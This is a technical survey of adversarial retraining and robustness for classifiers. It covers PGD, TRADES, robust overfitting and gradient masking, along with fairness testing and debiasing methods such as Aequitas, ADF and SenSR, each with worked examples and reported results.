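- *High confidence* means that an account flagged with at least 98% confidence stays flagged if the spammer changes any one cheap feature.
- *Redundancy* extends this to groups of related features, so that a spammer has to change features from at least two groups to escape.
- The *small neighbourhood* property limits the effect of slight changes to any number of features at once.

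The ensemble with all five properties detected 5.4 percentage points fewer spammers than plain XGBoost, with almost the same false positive rate. In cryptojacking detection, an ensemble with four of the properties still detected every malicious site in the test set, but its false positive rate was 3.2%, compared with 0.3% for plain XGBoost. That is roughly 19 false alarms instead of 2 among the test set's about 600 harmless sites.

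Developers could also stop spammers from exploiting features they can change cheaply by removing those features from the model. When Chen and colleagues tried this on the spam-link data, the detection rate dropped to 79.9%. An ensemble that kept the features but satisfied the high-confidence property detected 97.6% of spam links, close to the 99.0% of plain XGBoost. However, it flagged 5.4% of harmless links, compared with 1.5% for plain XGBoost, and ensembles for this dataset took a median of three days to train.

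## Retraining a model on adversarial examples

Monotonic constraints need features with a known direction, such as income or debt. Photographs have none, because brightening a given pixel doesn't always make an image more likely, or always less likely, to show a cat. Large image classifiers are also too big for a solver to verify completely. Developers who want to protect them rely mainly on adversarial retraining, which has four steps:

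1. They state the threat model. In the most common benchmark, the attacker knows every weight of the model and can change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. They search within those limits for the change that does the most damage.
3. They train the model to give the changed image the same label as the original.
4. They test the model with attacks that the training didn't use.

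The benchmark images usually come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the second and third steps as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

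The loss $L$ is large when a model with weights $\theta$ confidently gives the changed input $x+\delta$ a label other than the correct one, $y$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that the threat model allows, and the inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging one. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights, since training aims to make that average as small as possible. Ordinary training solves the same problem with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

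If a model had almost no loss under the worst change to every input, no attack within the threat model could fool it. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the search for the worst change can miss it. To test how much a search might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran one from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, but there could still be rare points with higher losses that gradients don't lead to.

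The outer problem is simpler. Developers update the weights on each attacked image as they would on an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method is the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

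$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by the full limit $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, which works well where the loss is close to linear. Where the loss is curved, the best direction at the starting point may be wrong further away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and checks the direction again after each one:

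1. Start at a random point within the allowed limits around the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each feature by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a feature is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8.

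### What retraining does to a linear classifier

A linear classifier shows exactly what an attacker can achieve. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), it answers "positive" when the weighted sum of three features is above zero, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first and third features and raises the second. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. In general, if $y$ is +1 or −1 and $b$ is a constant, the lowest margin an attacker can force is

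$$y(w^\top x + b) - \epsilon\sum_j |w_j|.$$

The fast gradient sign method finds this worst case exactly. Even a simple classifier can be very vulnerable to this attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The search is just as easy for any model that is monotonic in every feature, because the attacker reaches the lowest possible score by moving each feature as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the score. Running the model once at that point shows whether any allowed change could turn a "positive" into a "negative".

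Retraining on attacked examples pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with equal force, whatever its size. A weight survives only if its feature separates the classes by more than the attacker can undo. Suppose the third feature is 0.02 for every positive example and −0.02 for every negative one. It predicts the class perfectly on clean data, but an attacker who can move it by 0.1 can easily reverse it, so retraining reduces its weight to zero. For simplicity, suppose the other weights don't change. A positive example with features (0.30, 0.28, 0.02) then gets these scores:

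| Weights | Original score | Largest possible fall | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The retrained classifier classifies this example correctly under every allowed change, but it no longer uses a feature that was useful on clean data. Doubling all the weights instead wouldn't have helped, because it would have doubled both the margin and the amount by which an allowed change could reduce it.

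This resembles L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on the total size of the weights, but the L1 penalty never goes away, whereas the effect of attacked examples fades once the model classifies them confidently. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a network trained well against changes of 0.25 per pixel, but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left the error on the training set above 5%.

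### When to run the search

The option that takes the least compute is to attack the trained model once, store the resulting examples and retrain on them. But those examples target the old weights. If retraining reverses the sign of a weight in a linear classifier, for instance, a stored change to that feature now pushes the classifier toward the correct answer.

Adversarial examples made to fool an ordinarily trained model can have little effect on an adversarially trained one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 86.0% of images that an attacker had changed to fool an ordinarily trained copy. When the attacker targeted the network itself, accuracy fell to 45.8%. A developer who tested only with stored examples made against the ordinary copy would have concluded that the network was almost immune to attack.

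Repeating the attack after each round of retraining keeps the examples closer to the model's current weaknesses. COMET searches for monotonicity counterexamples after each round because its solver is too slow to run at every training step. The model can still adapt to the existing examples between rounds.

Attacking at every training step avoids this but takes the most computation. With 50,000 images and a seven-step attack, attacking each image once takes 350,000 gradient computations, and five rounds take 1.75 million. Attacking each image in each of 200 passes through the data takes 70 million. This is feasible for images, but much harder when each adversarial example has to be a working malware file or a persuasive prompt for a language model.

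### TRADES and the price of robustness

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method that lets developers choose how much clean accuracy to give up, which the min-max objective doesn't. TRADES starts by splitting a model's errors under attack into inputs the model gets wrong anyway and inputs it gets right until someone changes them. The paper's best-known CIFAR-10 model got 15.1% of clean images wrong, and an attack made it get another 28.3% wrong, so its total error under attack was 43.4%.

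TRADES has a separate term for each group:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big].$$

The first term compares the prediction $f(x)$ on the clean input with the correct label. The second compares $f(x)$ with the prediction on the worst changed input $x'$, which rewards the model for giving both inputs the same answer. A larger $\beta$, which the paper writes as $1/\lambda$, puts more weight on robustness. The second term doesn't use the label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled data.

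Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of network with different values of $\beta$ and attacked it with 20-step PGD:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, digits | Robust accuracy, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

(For the digits, the attack had 40 steps.) On photographs, each further gain in robustness sacrifices more clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the first increase is worthwhile once about 19% of inputs are attacks, but the second only once about 47% are. Few systems face that many attacks, so a high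 $\beta$ makes sense mainly where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Sometimes a classifier can't be both fully accurate on clean inputs and robust to attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a line divided into stripes as wide as the attacker's reach, with the correct class alternating from one stripe to the next. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can always make it wrong by moving the input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. Photographs of cats and ships are rarely that close together, so this example doesn't prove that image classifiers must lose accuracy to become robust.

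### How robust image classifiers have become

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3% but gave the network 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. They also found that robustness needs a large network. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

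Later work added far more data and computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, combined TRADES with hundreds of millions of synthetic images from image generators. Their best network reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, partly because each training step with a ten-step attack requires about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

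They chose the network's size with the help of scaling laws, which they fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. In a simplified form, the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, beat that 267-million-weight model by about one point.

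The constant $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. It implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

To find out why accuracy would level off, they showed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people classified all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy under this attack would be 90.5%. That is close to the predicted ceiling, although three colleagues are a very small sample. Retraining may have the same problem, because attacks during training also produced such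 images in preliminary tests. Keeping their original labels then teaches the model wrong answers.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In July 2026, the top entries on its three main benchmarks all used MeanSparse, which modifies networks after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench entries with ordinary models. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy for all entries whose exact architecture also has a published result from ordinary training.

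| Benchmark | Largest change (out of 255) | Clean accuracy of top model | Robust accuracy of top model | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

For other entries, Bunzel used a similar architecture as a stand-in, but those figures are unreliable for CIFAR-100. Bunzel lists the top model as 20.2 points less accurate than its stand-in, apparently after comparing the model's 75.1% on CIFAR-100 with the stand-in's 95.3% on CIFAR-10, which is much easier.

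Larger models trained on more data have improved both clean and robust accuracy since 2017, which shows that part of the early loss of accuracy came from small networks and too little data. But the top robust CIFAR-10 model remains 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier, and the newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Newer methods still involve a trade-off. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 5.0 points in robust accuracy for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

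### Robustness only to the training attack

A model can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large changes made by a one-step attack, the networks learned to recognise the narrow range of patterns that the attack produces. They did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack. Testing with only the training attack would have missed this lack of robustness.

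The failure can also appear suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained on one-step attacks loses the resistance it had been developing to multi-step attacks, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. This undermines attempts to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. *SORA* (2026) argues that many fast methods hide a large amount of extra work, because developers have to adjust the settings repeatedly to keep training stable. A method that looks several times faster may therefore save much less time in practice.

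Retrained models can also fail on changes just outside the threat model. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger than that. Developers should therefore also test models on slightly larger changes and on other changes a real attacker could make, such as rotating the image.

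### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often get worse with longer training, whereas ordinary networks usually get better, or at least no worse. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy throughout. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

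The remedy is to attack a separate validation set during training and keep the version of the model with the lowest error on the attacked examples. Accuracy on clean examples isn't a good guide to when to stop training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error on clean validation images stayed flat while the error on attacked ones kept changing, so they used the attacked ones to decide when to stop.

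Early stopping also explains much of the apparent advantage of TRADES. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from the older method. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The 56.6% and 56.8% figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose when to stop training.

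Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on the weights and several ways of varying the training images. None of these worked better on its own than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes worked better, though the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. This may be one reason later methods benefit so much from synthetic images.

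### Gradient masking

Most attacks use the model's gradients, so a defence can block them by making those gradients useless. This is called gradient masking, and the adversarial examples still exist after it. Suppose a developer adds a step to the original linear classifier that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. The example with features (0.30, 0.28, 0.02) becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0), with a score of 0.30. A tiny change to any feature has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the features unchanged. But the earlier attack still works, because it changes the features to (0.20, 0.38, −0.08), which round to (0.2, 0.4, −0.1) and give a score of −0.05. An attacker can find this change by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

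*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways defences spoil gradients. Some defences, like rounding, make gradients incorrect or remove them. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes with each computation. Very deep computations can also make gradients vanish or explode. The paper examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Attacks that accounted for these effects cut the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences to between 0% and 15%, according to figures Zhang and colleagues collected.

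Gradient masking can also happen by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that TRADES masks gradients at some settings of $\beta$, the learning rate and the batch size.

Several test results should make a developer suspicious:

- An attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), gradients should give an attacker an advantage if they are sound.
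- Examples computed on a different model succeed where direct attacks fail. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication of masking.
- Accuracy stays high when the attacker can do almost anything. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of 0.7 per pixel, since changes of 0.5 are enough to turn every image the same grey.
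- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or starting points. This means that the first attack was too weak, whether or not the gradients are masked. On Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20.

Goodfellow and colleagues' early results show the second sign faintly. Their retrained digit-recognition network misclassified 17.9% of the adversarial examples made to fool it and 19.6% of those made to fool the original network. The gap is small, but it suggests that the one-step attack understated the retrained network's weakness.

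A defence can show none of these signs and still be unsound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to a popular list of five signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a conclusive test.

AutoAttack makes testing more consistent by fixing its settings in advance, so that researchers can't choose weak ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which targets particular wrong answers. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's creators applied it to more than 50 published defences, it lowered the robust accuracy of all but one, often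 by more than 10 points.

A fixed set of attacks can't account for every defence, so developers still need the adaptive attacks that Carlini and colleagues call for. Experts must spend time working out how each defence might fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this work unaided.

### Realistic changes to tabular data

Allowing the same size of change to every pixel is reasonable, because all pixels use the same scale and a small change to any of them is hard to see. The features of a loan application use different scales, so a change of 1 is trivial for annual income but large for the number of dependants. Some features also move together, such as age and number of dependants, and an applicant can't change others at all. Training against equal-sized changes therefore protects the model from impossible applications while neglecting realistic ones.

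Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit on the size of a change $\delta$ with

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon,$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ determines how much each change counts. It can forbid changes to fixed features, or allow larger changes to features that matter more to the prediction. It can also use the correlations in the data. In that version, the limit applies to the Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, where $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and how the features move together.

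Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.05. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives a distance of 3.16, because that combination is much rarer in the data. The usual measure treats the two changes as equally large.

Erdemir and colleagues tested their method on credit risk and Twitter spam. During training, they attacked only the risky applicants and the spammers, since nobody gains from looking like a risky applicant or a spammer. For credit, they used 12 features from the German Credit data and an attack designed to escape an expert's notice. All the non-uniform versions of the method caught more of the 155 disguised applications than training with equal-sized changes did, at every size of change they tried. But the dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so this is limited evidence.

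The spam test had 3,885 spam examples and 4,386 legitimate ones. This table compares training with equal-sized changes to training with changes that follow the correlations among legitimate users. The average size of the changes is 1 in both cases. Every row except the first shows the share of attacks that the detector withstood.

| Test | Equal-sized changes | Changes that follow correlations |
|---|---|---|
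| Clean accuracy | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| Fast gradient sign, limit 0.5 | 40.2% | 81.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, limit 1 | 33.0% | 79.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| JSMA attack | 52.9% | 72.9% |
| DeepFool attack | 53.2% | 88.8% |

None of these attacks takes correlations into account, so the advantage isn't limited to attacks that resemble the training. The advantage is much smaller when the training changes are small. At an average size of 0.1, the detector withstood 28.7% of the weaker fast gradient sign attacks, compared with 24.1% when trained with equal-sized changes. The trade-off with clean accuracy also remains, as the new method's clean accuracy fell from 91.9% at that size to 87.6% at size 1.

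Erdemir and colleagues also tried to prove, with a solver-based method, that no change within a given region would let a spammer escape detection. With the usual equal-sized region, the proof succeeded for 43.0% of 1,000 spammers after the new training and 34.7% after the old. When the region followed the correlations, it succeeded for about 80% after either kind of training. The two regions contain different changes, so the higher rate doesn't mean the guarantee is stronger.

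Correlations make an unrealistic change less likely but don't rule it out. The spam data include the number of accounts a user follows, the number of followers and the ratio between them. The method treats all three as separate continuous quantities, so training may produce an account whose ratio doesn't match its counts. Developers can avoid this by changing only the two counts, rounding them to whole numbers and recalculating the ratio.

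## Retraining a model on cases of unfair treatment

Developers can use the same loop of searching and retraining against discrimination. They search for unfair cases, where two people get different decisions but differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or gender, or in other ways that shouldn't matter. Suppose the loan scorer's cut-off is 0.58, and it gives a man 0.60 and an otherwise identical woman 0.55. It approves the man and rejects the woman. A tester can tell this is unfair without knowing whether either applicant would have repaid.

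### Searching for unfair cases

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a program that draws random inputs, changes only the protected attribute and measures how often the decision changes. The paper compared this rate with the gap in favourable decisions between groups. One decision-tree model, which its designers had modified to avoid gender discrimination, favoured men in some cases and women in others, so the gap between the two groups was only 0.5 percentage points. But changing the gender altered the decision for 11.3% of inputs, and changing race altered it for 38.4%.

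Random search takes a long time when unfair cases are rare. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) therefore introduces Aequitas, which searches in two phases. It first draws random inputs until it has some unfair cases. If 1% of all inputs are unfair, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. It then searches near each case by changing one unprotected feature at a time, up or down by one unit, and favours the features and directions that have already produced unfair cases. This works because models usually give similar inputs similar outputs, so inputs close to an unfair case are often unfair too. The share of unfair cases among the generated inputs rose from 3.5% with random search to 70.3% with Aequitas for a classifier designed to be fair, but only from 0.3% to 2.9% for a neural network.

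Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, adapted the search to neural networks. Their program, ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder), uses gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do:

1. It takes a real record and makes a copy with a different protected attribute, choosing the value that changes the output most.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for both records. Where the two gradients agree on a feature's direction, it moves that feature by one unit in both records.
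3. It repeats this until the two records get different decisions or it reaches a limit of ten rounds.
4. It then searches near each unfair pair, mostly changing features that hardly affect the output, so that the two decisions stay different.

Given the same number of attempts on a census dataset with age as the protected attribute, ADF found 256,980 unfair cases and Aequitas found 6,045.

### Relabelling and retraining

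Both people in an unfair pair should get the same label, but a lender could satisfy the principle of equal treatment by approving both or rejecting both. Udeshi and colleagues suggest choosing the label by majority vote among several classifiers, though they treat labelling as a separate problem. A vote may not help if all the classifiers were trained on the same biased records.

Aequitas adds the cases in stages, because generated people don't follow the distribution of real ones and too many of them would distort the training data. It first adds a random selection equal to 1–2% of the training set, then 2–4%, then 4–8%, and so on. After each stage it estimates the share of unfair inputs from new random samples, and it stops when that share no longer falls. For ADF, the developers added a random 5% of the cases found. These are some of the results on new random inputs:

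| Search | Model | Protected attribute | Unfair inputs before | Unfair inputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Decision tree, census | Gender | 0.48% | 0.03% |
| Aequitas | Neural network, census | Gender | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| Aequitas | Random forest, census | Gender | 8.84% | 6.68% |
| ADF | Neural network, census | Age | 10.88% | 2.26% |
| ADF | Neural network, census | Race | 9.75% | 6.15% |
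| ADF | Neural network, German Credit | Age | 27.93% | 12.05% |

After retraining, the share of unfair cases fell by an average of 43.2% with Aequitas and 57.2% with ADF across all the models tested, but new samples still contained unfair cases for every model. The decision tree, which had few unfair cases to begin with, raised the Aequitas average considerably. In the three models with the most unfair cases, the share fell by only 22% to 25%.

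Neither paper reports accuracy after retraining, so their results don't show whether the improvement reduced it. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) reports that accuracy hardly changed and that retraining resolved more than 97% of unfair cases. However, the 97% figure covers cases the search had already found, so it is weak evidence of how many a new search would find.

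ADF also works on text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested classifiers that label online comments as toxic and looked for comments whose label changed when the program replaced one ethnic group, religion or country with another. Retraining resolved 60.2% of a separate set of unfair cases. Certified training, which minimises a computed upper limit on the loss from any such replacement, resolved 61.0% without searching for such comments.

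### When changing one attribute isn't enough

A common objection is that changing gender alone ignores other features that depend on gender. In the census data, changing a husband's gender to female leaves "husband" in the record. A real woman of equal ability might also have a different occupation or work fewer hours. A model that doesn't use gender as an input passes every such test, even if it uses these features as proxies for gender.

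Galhotra and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest also measuring discrimination on inputs that represent a system's real users. They cite the software that Amazon used to choose areas for free same-day delivery. It didn't use race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods because race was correlated with the features it used.

The searches can also produce people who couldn't exist. In one of ADF's worked examples, a record has the code 100 for a missing country of birth. The program treats the code as an ordinary number and changes it to 39, the highest valid country code. *Latent Imitator* (2023) points out that earlier methods don't guarantee that the cases they generate are natural. It searches a compressed representation of the data instead of changing the features directly.

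### Training against differences that shouldn't matter

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, deal with dependent features by changing how they measure distance between people. Their method, SenSR, treats certain directions in the data as sensitive and ignores any difference along them. If $P$ projects onto the sensitive directions, the distance is

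$$d(x,x')^2 = (x-x')^\top(I-P)(x-x').$$

Suppose the data have two features on comparable scales, and the sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8). Two people who differ by (0.6, 0.8) have a distance of 0, so the model should treat them alike. Two people who differ by (1, 0) have a distance of 0.8, because SenSR's distance excludes the part of the difference that lies along the sensitive direction.

Developers can find these directions in two ways. If the data include gender, they can train a simple model to predict gender from the other features and use the direction it finds, along with gender itself. They can also collect examples that experts consider comparable, such as people's names, and find the main directions in which those examples differ.

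SenSR then solves a version of the min-max problem from adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q:\,W(Q,Q_n)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $Q_n$ is the training data, $Q$ is a changed version of it, and $W$ is the average squared distance that the examples have to move to turn $Q_n$ into $Q$. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to this average, so the search can move some examples further than others. Moves along sensitive directions don't count towards the distance. At each step, SenSR finds the change to each example that maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times the squared distance. It raises $\lambda$ if the average is above $\epsilon$ and lowers it if the average is below. It then updates the model on the changed examples with their original labels, so if a biased reviewer wrongly rejected a woman, the model would learn to reject comparable men too.

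Yurochkin and colleagues prove that SenSR finds an approximately fair and accurate model if the chosen type of model includes one. More data shrinks most of the error in this guarantee, but not the part caused by choosing the wrong distance. The guarantee concerns the average loss, so a model could meet it and still treat a few people unfairly. By contrast, SMiLE's solver-based proofs cover every possible input.

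One experiment trained a network to classify words as positive or negative, then used it to score names. The ordinary network scored names common among white Americans 7.01 points higher on average than names common among African Americans. Training with SenSR, using sensitive directions learned from a list of New York baby names, cut this gap to 0.30, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. It also cut the gap between a sentence about Italian food and one about Mexican food from 4.10 to 0.23. Learning the directions from the test names instead reduced the racial gap to 0.11 but left a food gap of 1.11. A distance measure that fits one set of examples too closely may therefore work less well on other kinds of bias.

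### Adversarial debiasing

SenSR compares individuals, whereas adversarial debiasing targets gaps between groups. Let $L_P$ be the model's prediction loss and $L_A$ the loss of the second network, which tries to predict the protected attribute. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell update the model's weights $W$ by moving them in the opposite direction to

$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha\nabla_W L_A.$$

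The first term improves the model's predictions, and the last makes the second network's task harder. The middle term stops the first from cancelling the effect of the last. Suppose the gradient of $L_P$ is (3, 4), the gradient of $L_A$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 1. Without the middle term, the expression would be (2, 4), and a small step against it would help the second network by lowering its loss. The middle term removes (3, 0), leaving (−1, 4). A small step against this raises the second network's loss and still improves the model's predictions.

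Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell tested the method on predicting which people in the census data earned more than $50,000, aiming for equal error rates for men and women:

| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners classified as high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners classified as low | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates became almost equal. But the model recognised only two more of the 590 high-earning women (327 instead of 325), while the number of high-earning men it recognised fell from 2,062 to 1,840 out of 3,256. A lender that approved loans on this basis would equalise its error rates mainly by rejecting more men who qualified and approving more women who didn't.

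Training is also unstable. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell call it "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings quickly make it diverge. At first, their models often came closer to demographic parity than to the equal error rates they wanted. It helped to increase $\alpha$ gradually while reducing the size of the updates. They prove that the method achieves its fairness goal if both networks converge and the second is powerful enough, but they say most neural networks don't meet the proof's assumptions.

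*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on bias mitigation, describes a version of this method in the open-source toolkit AIF360. According to its sheet, the method leaves the predictions with no group information that the second network can use. A more powerful network might still find some.

### Consistent decisions and group gaps

Critics also object that treating individuals more consistently doesn't necessarily reduce the gaps between groups. Yurochkin and colleagues compared several methods on the census data, measuring both individual consistency and group gaps. The "projected" network in this table had the sensitive directions removed from its inputs before training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and for low earners. The gaps are typical differences between groups in the share of people the model classifies correctly, in percentage points.

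| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same decision for any gender and race | Same decision for husband and wife | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| Projected network | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 6.8 | 5.5 |

The projected network supports the objection, because changing gender or race never altered its decision, but its gender gap was still 14.5 points. Galhotra and colleagues prove that if every combination of features is equally common, the gap in favourable decisions can't exceed the share of people whose decision changes with the protected attribute. In real data, men and women differ in other features too, so the proof doesn't apply. Monotonic fairness rules have the same limitation.

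SenSR improved both measures, with the smallest group gaps and the most consistent decisions for husbands and wives, even though its sensitive directions didn't directly include that distinction. However, it lost 4.0 points of balanced accuracy, and group gaps may not shrink on other data.

Adversarial debiasing more than halved the gender gap but made decisions less consistent than the ordinary network's. A simplified example from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell shows how this can happen. Members of one group average one point higher on some measurement. An ordinary model multiplies the measurement by 0.7 and adds 0.7 for members of that group. The debiased model multiplies the measurement by 0.6 and subtracts 0.6 for members of that group. The two groups then get the same average score, but people with the same measurement get different scores if they belong to different groups. If the groups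 were defined by race or sex, US lending rules would forbid this model.

### How adversarial training can create inequality

Training a model to resist attacks can make its performance less equal. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class, using the usual attack limit of 8 out of 255.

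| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image. Adversarial training protected images of cars far better than images of cats, and accuracy on clean images also fell much more for cats. The average robust accuracy of 43.6% does not show how poorly the model protects cats.

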